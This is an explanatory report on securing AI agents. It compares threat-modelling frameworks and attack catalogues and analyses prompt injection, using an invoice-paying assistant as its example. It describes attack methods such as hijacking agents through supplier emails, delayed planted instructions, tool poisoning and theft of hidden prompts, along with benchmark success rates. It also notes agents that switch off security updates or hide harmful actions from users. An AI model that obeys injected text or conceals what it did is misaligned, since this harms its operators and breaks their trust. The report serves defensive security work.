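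The case for a separate framework is stronger for networks of agents. Sotiropoulos sorts agents into eight types of deployment and picks out the entries that matter most for each. The seven for a single agent that a company builds in-house leave out supply chain vulnerabilities, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. Those three become prominent when a company connects its agents to each other or to outside parties. The invoice assistant would count as a single in-house agent if the company ran all three of its MCP servers, but not once the assistant began passing disputed bills to somebody else's agent.

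### MAESTRO and the limits of STRIDE

A security team can learn from a list of ten risks what to look for, but not where in the system to look. For that, many teams use STRIDE, a threat-modelling method from Microsoft that dates from 1999. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws the system as a diagram of processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, then considers which of the six threats could affect each element.

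This works well for the invoice portal. Suppliers are outside actors, and an attacker might impersonate them. The invoice database is a data store, and someone might tamper with the amounts in it.

*Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, from the security firm Bishop Fox, explains why the method is harder to use with an agent. A single agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor. It can also be a trusted insider for one process and a possible attacker for another. The invoice assistant fits this description, since it matches invoices, keeps notes, carries text from emails to the payment system and makes requests under its own account.

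An analyst could instead draw the assistant as several elements, with its memory as a data store and the software around the model as a process. That would restore much of STRIDE's usefulness, since analysts normally consider all six threats for a process. It would help less with the six agencies' example of an agent that turns off security updates to avoid restarts. No one has impersonated the agent or raised its privileges, and an authorised change is hard to classify as tampering.

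In February 2025, Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposed an alternative on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome, divides an agent system into seven layers:

- foundation models
- data operations
- agent frameworks
- deployment and infrastructure
- evaluation and observability
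- security and compliance
- the agent ecosystem, meaning the wider setting in which agents meet users and other agents

The team looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that cross between layers. For the invoice assistant, a false note in memory is a threat in the data operations layer. The agent framework, the software that runs the loop, can then turn that note into a bad payment request. If the logs record each tool call but not the note behind it, the evaluation and observability layer also fails, and investigators may never find the cause. A STRIDE analysis could uncover each of these problems. MAESTRO's advantage, if it has one, is that it directs the team to look for the connection between them.

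Supporters of MAESTRO present it as adding to existing security work. Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* describes it as building on STRIDE, on PASTA, which simulates attacks, and on LINDDUN, which deals with privacy. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO*, a guide to using the method, presents it as a complement to OWASP's list of threats to agents. By April 2025, OWASP had used MAESTRO in its own guide to multi-agent systems.

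More layers mean more work. In the podcast episode *Decoding Mastro*, threat-modelling practitioners Tarandach, Coles and Romeo discussed whether developers would find the method too complex. A year after the method appeared, Leath and Huang (2026) wrote in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that companies already had agents in production but no threat models for them, and that the cause was not a lack of knowledge. If they are right, another conceptual framework would do little for these companies, and tools that fit threat modelling into developers' daily work might do more.

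### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

If agents need their own security frameworks, existing frameworks should have gaps that agent-specific ones fill. Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure this in March 2026 by scoring 16 frameworks against a list of threats to multi-agent systems.

They began with a technical description of such systems that ran to 86 chapters. A generative AI model went through it looking for threats, with instructions to explain how each one differed from the risks NIST and others had already documented for single AI systems. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the final taxonomy has 193 main items in nine categories:

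- agent-tool coupling (21 items)
- data leakage (34)
- injection (7)
- identity and provenance (19)
- memory poisoning (16)
- non-determinism (34)
- trust exploitation (34)
- timing and monitoring (12)
- workflow architecture (16)

Many of the threats concern how agents combine. Under agent-tool coupling, for example, a person may approve a request to schedule follow-up emails without seeing that it triggers five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records.

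Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 on every item. A 1 meant minimal guidance, a 2 meant moderate or indirect coverage, and a 3 meant a direct and specific mitigation. Nguyen and colleagues counted an item as covered if it scored at least 2.

| Framework | Written for agents? | Share of items covered |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Yes | 65.3% |
| US Defense Department generative AI toolkit (2024) | No | 62.2% |
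| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services authors | Yes | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems | No | 52.8% |
| ENISA framework, from the EU's cybersecurity agency (2023) | No | 50.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | 48.7% |
| Google's approach to secure agents | Yes | 44.0% |
| US Government Accountability Office framework (2021) | No | 40.9% |

The lowest score was 6.2%, for a set of ethical guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, also part of the US Defense Department.

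OWASP's work on agents covers the most items, as supporters of separate frameworks would expect. But it covers only six more of the 193 items than the Defense Department's toolkit, which is for generative AI in general. Google's framework for agents covers fewer items than ENISA's, which came out before today's kind of agents were common. Evidently, a framework written for agents doesn't necessarily cover a broad range of the threats to them.

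The figures for specific mitigations better support the case for separate frameworks. OWASP's documents do best, but they offer a specific mitigation for only 14.5% of the threats. MITRE ATLAS offers one for 9.8%, and the Defense Department's toolkit for less than 5%.

Another of the 16, a guide the Defense Department published in July 2025, is a more direct test of the extension approach because it adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to AI. Nguyen and colleagues found it strong on infrastructure, where ordinary controls for configuration, access and logging apply, but found no applicable controls for misleading tool descriptions or for prompt injection through web content. The guide also assumes that administrators set permissions explicitly, whereas agents may pass authority to each other in conversation. These gaps are probably the study's best evidence that agents need new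 material, though NIST could add it to its planned overlays.

#### A mistake in the abstract

OWASP's documents cover 126 of the 193 items, so the claim in the paper's abstract that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category" cannot be right. A framework that covered no more than half of each category could cover at most 95 items. The category scores also contradict the claim, since OWASP's documents averaged 2.16 on identity and provenance, which is possible only if at least 11 of the 19 items in that category scored 2 or more.

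The abstract may misstate a different claim about averages across all 16 frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues set an average of 1.6 as the point at which most frameworks give meaningful coverage, and no category reached it. Memory poisoning came closest at 1.578. Non-determinism had the lowest average at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340.

Nguyen and colleagues found that no framework had an established set of countermeasures for non-determinism, an agent's tendency to act differently on the same task. The Defense Department's toolkit did best, with an average of 1.68, because it requires continuous monitoring. A company can monitor its agents without waiting for a new framework, although monitoring reveals erratic behaviour and does not prevent it.

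#### How much weight the scores can bear

The weakest part of the study is its threat list, which was generated by AI and had only one reviewer in the first round. Nguyen and colleagues describe the items as plausible attacks, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities. They also call the paper an initial version and say the literature survey is still under way. Some items look like ordinary infrastructure problems, including one on attacks against containers, the isolated packages in which much modern software runs. That would help explain why general frameworks covered about half of a list meant to exclude familiar risks. The scoring may also explain it, since a framework can score a 2 by giving only indirect guidance.

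Counting every item equally distorts the totals. Injection has 7 items and non-determinism has 34, so a framework could omit prompt injection, the first entry on OWASP's language-model list, and lose less than 4% of its coverage. Five items received the lowest score for every framework. Three of them concern particular planning algorithms that many agents don't use, and another is a catch-all for "other" risks, which no framework could be expected to address.

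Nguyen and colleagues do not say who assigned the scores or whether a second person checked them. OWASP's entry consists of five documents, so it has more chances to mention a threat than a single short guide. Above all, the scores measure the content of the documents, and the study did not test any of the recommended controls against an attack, so a company could follow the top-scoring framework and still suffer a breach. The study is useful as a rough map of the topics each framework covers, but a company shouldn't choose among the top three by their rank.

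### The objection that there are too many frameworks

Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely* expects readers to see MAESTRO as "yet another framework", but says Huang had found gaps in the existing methods that justified a new one.

Anyone who writes a new framework can give the same reply, and companies then have to read them all. A security team responsible for the invoice assistant could already consult OWASP's three lists, MAESTRO, the six agencies' guidance and several NIST publications, with NIST's overlays still to come. The same problem also has different names. When an email misdirects the assistant, OWASP's agentic list calls it goal hijack and its language-model list calls it prompt injection, while the six agencies might describe the result as a confused deputy. Security companies have a commercial interest in new categories of risk, and some sponsor OWASP's work.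 That doesn't make the categories wrong, but it is a reason to ask what each new one adds.

To connect the frameworks, OWASP published the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) on 1 September. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU's AI Act, and frameworks from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The team could look up memory poisoning and see which related controls the company already has and where it has none. OWASP (2026) announced the crosswalk together with the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcing rules while an agent runs.

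A crosswalk reduces duplicate work, but someone has to revise it whenever one of the frameworks changes. Its links can also make an agent seem safer than it is, because an agent can satisfy a relevant control such as AC-6 and still do harm, as in Anthropic's salary example.

The crosswalk may help the case for extending existing frameworks as much as the case for separate ones, because a company can keep its current standard and use OWASP's list as a checklist. Cascading failures and rogue agents are the entries to look up first, because they have the fewest counterparts in the older lists and are the most likely to need controls that nobody has written yet.

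## The view that the model itself must be secured

In many of OWASP's ten risks for agents, a language model misinterprets its input and requests a harmful action. People who hold the third view want security work to focus on the model, because it is the only component that interprets what the agent reads.

The software around the invoice assistant can check a payment's amount and the payee's account, but it can't interpret an email. If a dishonest supplier's email led the model to treat a disputed invoice as settled, the payment would pass every check. The company could require a clerk to approve such payments and add rules as other tricks came to light, but the clerk would soon be reading most of the emails again. On this view, an agent with an easily misled model will either fail or need so many restrictions that it is of little use. The six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk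 tasks gives some idea of how much usefulness could be lost.

Rules outside the model can also fail to stop an attack that spans several exchanges. Some agents block certain tools whenever untrusted text has entered the current exchange. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a technique in which planted instructions take effect only in a later exchange, when the block may no longer apply. The technique would fail against a model that never accepted the instructions.

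Another argument for securing the model is that many systems use the same models and therefore share their weaknesses, as MITRE points out. An attack that works on one company's agent may work on many others. If a developer makes one of those models harder to mislead, every company that uses it benefits, including companies with no security staff.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on models

NIST's taxonomy gives model security a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, which includes language models. They classify each attack by its stage, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows.

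Attacks happen during either training or deployment. As in the rest of computer security, an attacker's goal may be to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong results (a violation of integrity) or extract private information. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets round limits that the owner has placed on the model's output. An attacker on generative AI may control some of the training data, the model itself, the queries it receives, or resources that it reads while running, such as documents and web pages. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works inside. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to test a defence against the worst case.

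An attacker who emails the invoice assistant acts at the deployment stage, controls a resource and probably has only black-box access to the model. An unjustified payment would violate integrity, and a leaked price list would violate privacy.

In slides about the 2025 edition, Vassilev lists agents among the new material, but the edition's section on agents is only two paragraphs long. In it, Vassilev and colleagues explain that agents inherit the weaknesses of the generative models they use to plan and act. Tools make these weaknesses more dangerous, because a hijacked agent could run an attacker's code or send out data. They describe security research on agents as "still in its early stages", which was a fair description in March 2025. Their index of attacks has no separate entry for an agent's memory or for messages between agents.

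### How MITRE ATLAS records attacks on agents

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, updates its ATLAS catalogue far more often. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. Each tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal at one point in an operation, such as gaining access or stealing data. Under each tactic, MITRE lists techniques for achieving it and links them to mitigations and case studies. Of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 release, 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The exceptions are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one. This overlap supports the case for extending existing standards, since attackers on AI systems evidently go through much the same stages as other attackers.

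Each technique also has a label for the kind of system it affects (predictive, generative, agentic or general enterprise) and a maturity grade. "Feasible" means roughly that research has shown the technique to be possible, "demonstrated" that someone has made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. The grades don't show how often attackers use a technique.

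Agents have taken up much of the recent work. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records a group of additions that autumn, including stealing credentials from an agent's configuration and sending data out through its tools. MITRE also renamed an older technique, "LLM Plugin Compromise", as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Later additions in MITRE's data include:

- destroying data through an agent's tools (November 2025, realized)
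- using a victim's own agent as a channel for controlling a compromised system (January 2026, demonstrated)
- poisoning an agent's tools (March 2026, realized)
- taking over a computer through an agent that runs on it (March 2026, demonstrated)

One MITRE entry describes a technique that closely resembles the invoice assistant case. Attackers submit text through a public channel, such as an email address or a help desk, and wait for an AI system to read it. MITRE mentions instructions hidden in images and invoices, and grades the technique as demonstrated.

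Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS moved to monthly releases. The project they describe finished a phase of work in April and contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. By August, ATLAS had 170 techniques and 57 case studies, according to EC-Council, a security training organisation. In February, MITRE (2026) also mapped attacks on the OpenClaw agent framework to ATLAS to look for the techniques that attackers depend on most. Defenders who block one of those could stop several attacks.

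The two catalogues are becoming less distinct. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among the October additions to ATT&CK, so a security team that follows only ATT&CK will now come across some of them.

### What carries over from older attacks on models

Prompt injection is the attack most similar to evasion. Both use an input to make a trained model misbehave, and in both cases an attack developed on one model may work on another. Vassilev and colleagues report that text triggers found with open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have also worked on closed ones.

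The comparison with evasion attacks fails because a manipulated email is harder to define than a manipulated image. An altered image in an evasion attack usually stays close to the original by some measure of distance, so researchers can define a robust classifier as one that gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance of the original. Emails have no obvious equivalent measure, since changing one word can turn a legitimate request into a fraudulent one, and an attacker can also write a new email from scratch.

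The same difficulty applies to defences. One way to protect a classifier is to run it on many randomly altered copies of an input and combine the answers. Researchers have adapted this method to language models, but it requires many extra runs and may worsen the output. Labels are easy to combine, but it is less clear how to combine ten different plans for handling an invoice. Filters that read only an agent's final answer would also miss the attacks Nguyen and colleagues describe, which alter the agent's choice of tools while its answer stays harmless.

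Privacy attacks change more. The older ones recover facts about the training data, and the most rigorous defence against several of them is differential privacy. In its basic form, it requires that changing one record in the training set alter the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A small ε gives strong privacy. At 0.1, for example, the factor is about 1.1. Developers often accept much larger values to keep their results accurate. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, which used 19.61, a value that would permit a factor of more than 300 million in the basic form.

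An agent's secrets are mostly in its context, where this defence makes little sense because the invoice assistant's answer about a supplier has to change when that supplier's record changes. Stealing from the context can also be easier than stealing training data, because a model will sometimes repeat private material when asked. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a few fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for certain models and datasets. Agents also have access to more secrets. MITRE lists a technique in which an attacker uses an agent's tools to collect passwords from shared documents, code and chat. The most dependable protection is often to keep the secret away from the agent, which depends more on access control than on training.

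Attacks on availability used to mean flooding a model with requests or giving it inputs that took unusually long to process. With agents, one piece of planted text could set off a long series of tool calls or lead an agent to keep delegating tasks to itself. MITRE calls this agentic resource consumption and rates it only as feasible. The agent's operator may have to pay for outside services as well as for running the model. Agents may also run up these costs without an attack, as in the six agencies' example of agents that keep replanning.

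Ordinary software can handle much of this by capping an agent's rounds, tool calls or spending. A cap limits the cost but doesn't keep the agent running. If a planted email uses up the invoice assistant's daily budget by ten in the morning, the suppliers still don't get paid.

Model theft is largely unchanged. An attacker queries the model many times and uses the answers to train an imitation, perhaps to avoid paying for the original. MITRE grades this attack as realized. The imitation only has to be good enough for the job, so the attack can work despite the theoretical limits on extraction. Vassilev and colleagues cite results showing that exact extraction is impossible and that extracting even a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

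When a model is stolen, the loss falls mainly on its developer. A company that rents the model has less to lose directly, but the theft can still hurt it, because knowing the model's parameters helps attackers prepare stronger attacks. Agent theft differs from model theft in that much of an agent's value may be in its instructions, tool definitions and stored notes, which an attacker can copy without learning anything about the model's parameters.

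### Training a model to rank instructions

The defence that best fits this view is to train the model to give some sources of instructions more weight than others. In the invoice assistant, the developer's standing instructions would come first and the clerk's request second. Emails and tool results would come last, and the model would treat them as information rather than instructions.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then learns from examples of good answers, and often then from rewards for answers that people prefer. Ranking can form part of the later stages. In general terms, it works like this:

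1. The developer marks each part of the context with its source, so that the model has a signal to learn from.
2. The developer collects examples in which a lower-ranked source conflicts with a higher-ranked one, such as an email that tries to change the clerk's task.
3. Training rewards the model for continuing with the clerk's task and using the email only as information.
4. Other examples contain no conflict, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore every request in an email. A supplier who asks for a copy of a receipt may deserve one.

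The result is a learned tendency, because the markers are still part of the text the model processes and no separate mechanism enforces them. The ranking also becomes less clear when people delegate. If the clerk tells the assistant to follow any instructions in a supplier's email, those instructions carry the clerk's authority, and the model has to judge how far that authority extends.

Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly could still be deceived. A fraudster's email can falsely announce a new bank account without giving any instruction, and a model that treats emails as information may believe it. MITRE's entry on poisoned data sources covers misleading information as well as malicious instructions. Model developers would have to teach a model whom to believe as well as whom to obey, and that often depends on facts that only the company using the model has.

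Official assessments of the method, usually called instruction hierarchy, are cautious. NIST still called it a novel approach in January 2026. Vassilev and colleagues include it among defences that "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques" and warn that making a model more robust can make it less accurate. The evidence for this trade-off comes largely from older kinds of model, so it may not apply in full to instruction hierarchy.

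### A secure model in a badly designed system

An agent can do harm even when its model behaves perfectly. In July 2026, MITRE divided the poisoning of agent tools into three techniques. An attacker can put misleading text in a tool's description, make the tool return misleading results, or change its code so that it secretly does something extra. For example, an email tool with altered code might send the assistant's message correctly but also copy it to the attacker. Better training would not prevent this, because the model makes no mistake. Changing the code is also the only one of the three techniques that MITRE grades as realized. The other two work by misleading the model, and MITRE grades one as demonstrated and the other as feasible.

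*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) makes the objection more generally, listing attacks on model repositories, training infrastructure and software dependencies as threats that "individual model security cannot address". Cisco sells security products, and the report's comparison of frameworks is hard to take at face value. It gives Cisco's own framework a "yes" in all seven areas and gives ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for agent tools about two months earlier. The objection doesn't depend on those scores, because training a model well does not repair a compromised server or withdraw permissions that the company should never have granted.

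Most people who hold this view probably want to secure both the model and the system around it. Vassilev and colleagues wrote a taxonomy of attacks on models, yet they suggest treating models as untrusted components and designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output. One of their suggestions is to divide work among several models with different permissions. When NIST asked for advice on agents, it listed model-level controls, system-level controls and human oversight together. Anthropic, which trains models, recommended sandboxes and least privilege in its response.

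The disagreement is about how far a company should rely on the model. The invoice assistant's owner probably can't train a model, but it can choose one and decide what the assistant may do when the model gets something wrong. A more reliable model would justify wider permissions if the owner had a good way to measure its reliability. Even for defences against evasion and poisoning, which researchers have studied much longer, Vassilev and colleagues found published results "routinely incomparable" because the tests use different assumptions and methods.

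## Can a model be made to tell instructions from data?

How much the invoice assistant's owner can rely on its model depends largely on whether the model can tell the clerk's instructions from the text of a supplier's email. Ordinary software had a similar problem with SQL injection, and developers found a fix that works every time they apply it. People disagree about whether prompt injection could have such a fix.

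### Why SQL injection has a complete fix

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the company's invoice portal has a box where suppliers type an invoice number to check whether the company has paid. A careless developer might write code that pastes the supplier's text into an SQL command and sends the result to the database. Nothing in that command marks which characters came from the developer and which from the supplier. If the supplier types characters that mean something in SQL, they can change what the command does, and the database might return other suppliers' invoices or delete them.

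A parameterised query prevents this by changing the order of events:

1. The portal sends the database a command with a gap in it, in effect "find the invoice whose number is ___".
2. The database parses the command, meaning that it works out the command's structure and decides which operations to carry out.
3. The portal sends the supplier's text separately, as the value for the gap.
4. The database compares that text with the invoice numbers on file.

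The command is fixed before the database receives the supplier's text. If a supplier typed an entire SQL command into the box, the database would only search for an invoice with that text as its number. Nobody has to recognise the attack, and rewording it doesn't help the attacker. A developer who forgets to use the technique somewhere leaves that place open to attack, but the technique itself doesn't fail.

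The invoice assistant's model receives the clerk's request and the email together in its context, as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Nothing parses the request before the email arrives. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, given all the tokens so far. Any markers around the email are also tokens in that sequence.

A developer could have the model plan its work before it reads any email, as some designs for containing a misled model do. But a model eventually has to read the email, and what it reads has to affect what happens next.

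### The confused deputy

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. The NCSC published the article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

David C's argument starts from databases, which carry out instructions but store data or use it in queries. Because a database handles the two differently, a fix for SQL injection can enforce the difference. A language model makes no such distinction, since inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to put instructions first, mark the data for it or try to detect injections, but David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one. Prompt injection may therefore never be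 "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The original confused deputy was a compiler on a shared computer, described in a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The system's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive their debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

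Hardy's compiler correctly treated the file name as data, not as an instruction. Its only error was using its own authority for a request that should have depended on the user's. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines a file's name with permission to use it. A user who wants output in a certain file must supply a capability for that file, so the compiler no longer has to determine whose authority applies.

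That remedy is harder to apply to the invoice assistant. The payment software could refuse a request identified as coming from a supplier's email, but it receives only a tool call, which the model produced from the clerk's request and the emails together. Capabilities work when it is clear on whose behalf the deputy is acting, and the model's output doesn't reliably show this.

David C therefore advises companies to make attacks less likely and less damaging, to be wary of products that claim to stop them, and to consider whether to use a language model at all if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection. Websites adopted databases before most developers had protected them, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins.

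OpenAI conceded in the same month that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### What the argument establishes

David C's premise is sound for the models that companies use today: they have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so nothing guarantees by default that they will keep the two separate. But the premise doesn't rule out training a boundary into a model or designing a model that has one, so it doesn't support the article's stronger claim that the risk "can't be mitigated".

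Computer memory is a counterexample. It stores programs and data as the same kind of bits, and attackers long exploited this by getting computers to run data as code. Engineers later added ways to distinguish the two, such as a feature of ARM processors, mentioned by David C, that tags memory by purpose and enforces the tags. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes the same comparison, but notes that each protection blocked only particular kinds of attack. A full defence needed changes to hardware, programming languages and the software that runs programs.

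The paper also turns the informal argument into a proof. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In a standard model, the word "pay" gets the same embedding whether the clerk or a supplier wrote it. The proof shows that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that share embeddings in this way and lack "enforced control-data separation". This result applies to standard models, but it leaves open how well a model with enforced separation could prevent injection. Even in standard models, an imperfect defence might fail very rarely.

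Enforcing separation requires first deciding what to separate. A parameterised query can be strict because the supplier's text has one narrow use. The invoice assistant, however, needs an email to affect which invoice it looks up, how much it asks to pay and sometimes whether it goes back to the clerk with a question. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the aim as letting a model use untrusted content for information while preventing that content from changing its goals, permissions or rules for using tools. This aim is sensible, but the line can be hard to draw. For example, a supplier who asks the company to use a different order number is both giving information and making a request.

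### Models designed to separate the two

The survey describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful, but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". It suggests alternatives such as typed regions in the context, blocks of data that the model cannot treat as instructions, and attention mechanisms that account for each token's source. The difficulty is making such labels actually affect the model's behaviour.

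Some researchers have put the label into the embedding. Wu and colleagues' *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2025) adds a learned signal to each token that shows which part of the context it came from. ASIDE, a recent design, rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the word "pay" has different representations in the clerk's request and in an email. The surrounding software assigns these labels, so a supplier can't forge them in the text it sends.

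Labelled embeddings improve on markers in the text, but they don't separate instructions from data as strictly as a parser does. The model's later layers still combine information from all the tokens, and how much the label affects the result depends on training. A model whose training left it too weakly inclined to ignore instructions in emails could still act on them, whereas a database can't run the value that fills a placeholder in a query.

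*Heads of Security* (2026) finds that learned gates improve robustness when applied to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens while processing others. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) examines how a model represents the reserved tokens that chat software uses to mark off messages.

Some successes may also be weaker than they look. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that seemed to tell roles apart had partly learned shortcuts, such as giving more weight to text near the start of the context. A model that relies on such a shortcut can do well in a test and fail when an attacker arranges the text differently. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) attribute prompt injection to confusion about roles. In June 2026, Willison quoted a prediction that defence would remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve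 "genuine role perception".

Better results against a fixed set of attacks should count for little until someone has tested the new design with attacks tailored to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested.

### How often attacks succeed

Most of the measurements come from models without an architectural boundary between instructions and data, so they mainly show how much training can achieve. In January 2025, NIST reported that its baseline attacks hijacked a test agent 11% of the time and its new attacks 81% of the time. The models have changed since then, but later tests also show success rates rising sharply when the attacker improves.

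*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, the participant controlled part of an email, file or web page that an agent would read. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not mention it in its final reply to the user.

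Participants successfully attacked every model, including Meta's SecAlign 70B, which was built to resist prompt injection. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

The competition offers some support to each side. A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its general ability, which suggests that training can make models much more resistant. But the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, so the models appear to share a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training needs support from architectural and system-level defences. They gave attackers unusual advantages, including a view of the conversation and the exact action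 to aim for, and they describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single exchange. The research team includes staff of several companies whose models were tested and people from government institutes in the UK and US.

More recent figures come from system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both used a benchmark of attacks from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for the best model from another company in Anthropic's comparison. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for its predecessor,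 GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results don't rank the two companies precisely. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, whereas Anthropic left out its protections against prompt injection. Anthropic's results also include replies from older models, because its newer models pass requests to them when a classifier flags possible hacking or dangerous biology. The figures are now out of date, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

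In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks, such as instructions carried in a supplier's email, still succeed far more often than direct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI reports much lower failure rates for Astra, 0.01% and 0.21% respectively, and attributes the progress to training against an automated attacker.

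Anthropic's other tests produced very different rates. The table shows results with extended reasoning on and without specific protections against prompt injection. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Test and attempts allowed per scenario | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier automated attacker (200) | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 0.3%; 7 of 40 |
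| Coding, stronger automated attacker (200) | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 19.47%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen (200) | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 |
| Browsing the web (10) | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 2.09%; 7 of 110 | 0.28%; 2 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% because Gray Swan had trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The earlier figure evidently depended on the attacker's limits as well as the model's resistance. Both attackers had practised on the test scenarios, which a stranger writing to the invoice assistant could not do. Anthropic regards the second test as a stress test rather than a realistic threat.

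The coding results for Fable 5.1 partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response in the test with the earlier attacker. In both coding tests, all the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 were on requests handled by Opus 4.8.

Additional safeguards made attacks much less successful. When Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell to 18.21%, although it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. In the browser test, the company's strongest safeguards stopped every attack on the three models in the table. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reported that safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in an earlier browser test. A company choosing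 a model therefore needs to know whether a published figure describes the model alone or the whole product.

Opus 5's reported attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark also rose soon after launch. At launch, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on that benchmark and zero across 129 browser scenarios. By September, the Gray Swan figure was 4.8%. The benchmark had newer attacks by then, but Anthropic had also begun to count replies from the fallback models, so the increase can't be attributed to the new attacks alone.

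### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is about 63%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts the chance is again about 63%.

A success rate of around 1% for prompt injection attacks is realistic. Anthropic measured 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, against an attacker allowed 100 attempts per environment. Injection attacks on a correctly parameterised query never succeed, however many times the attacker tries.

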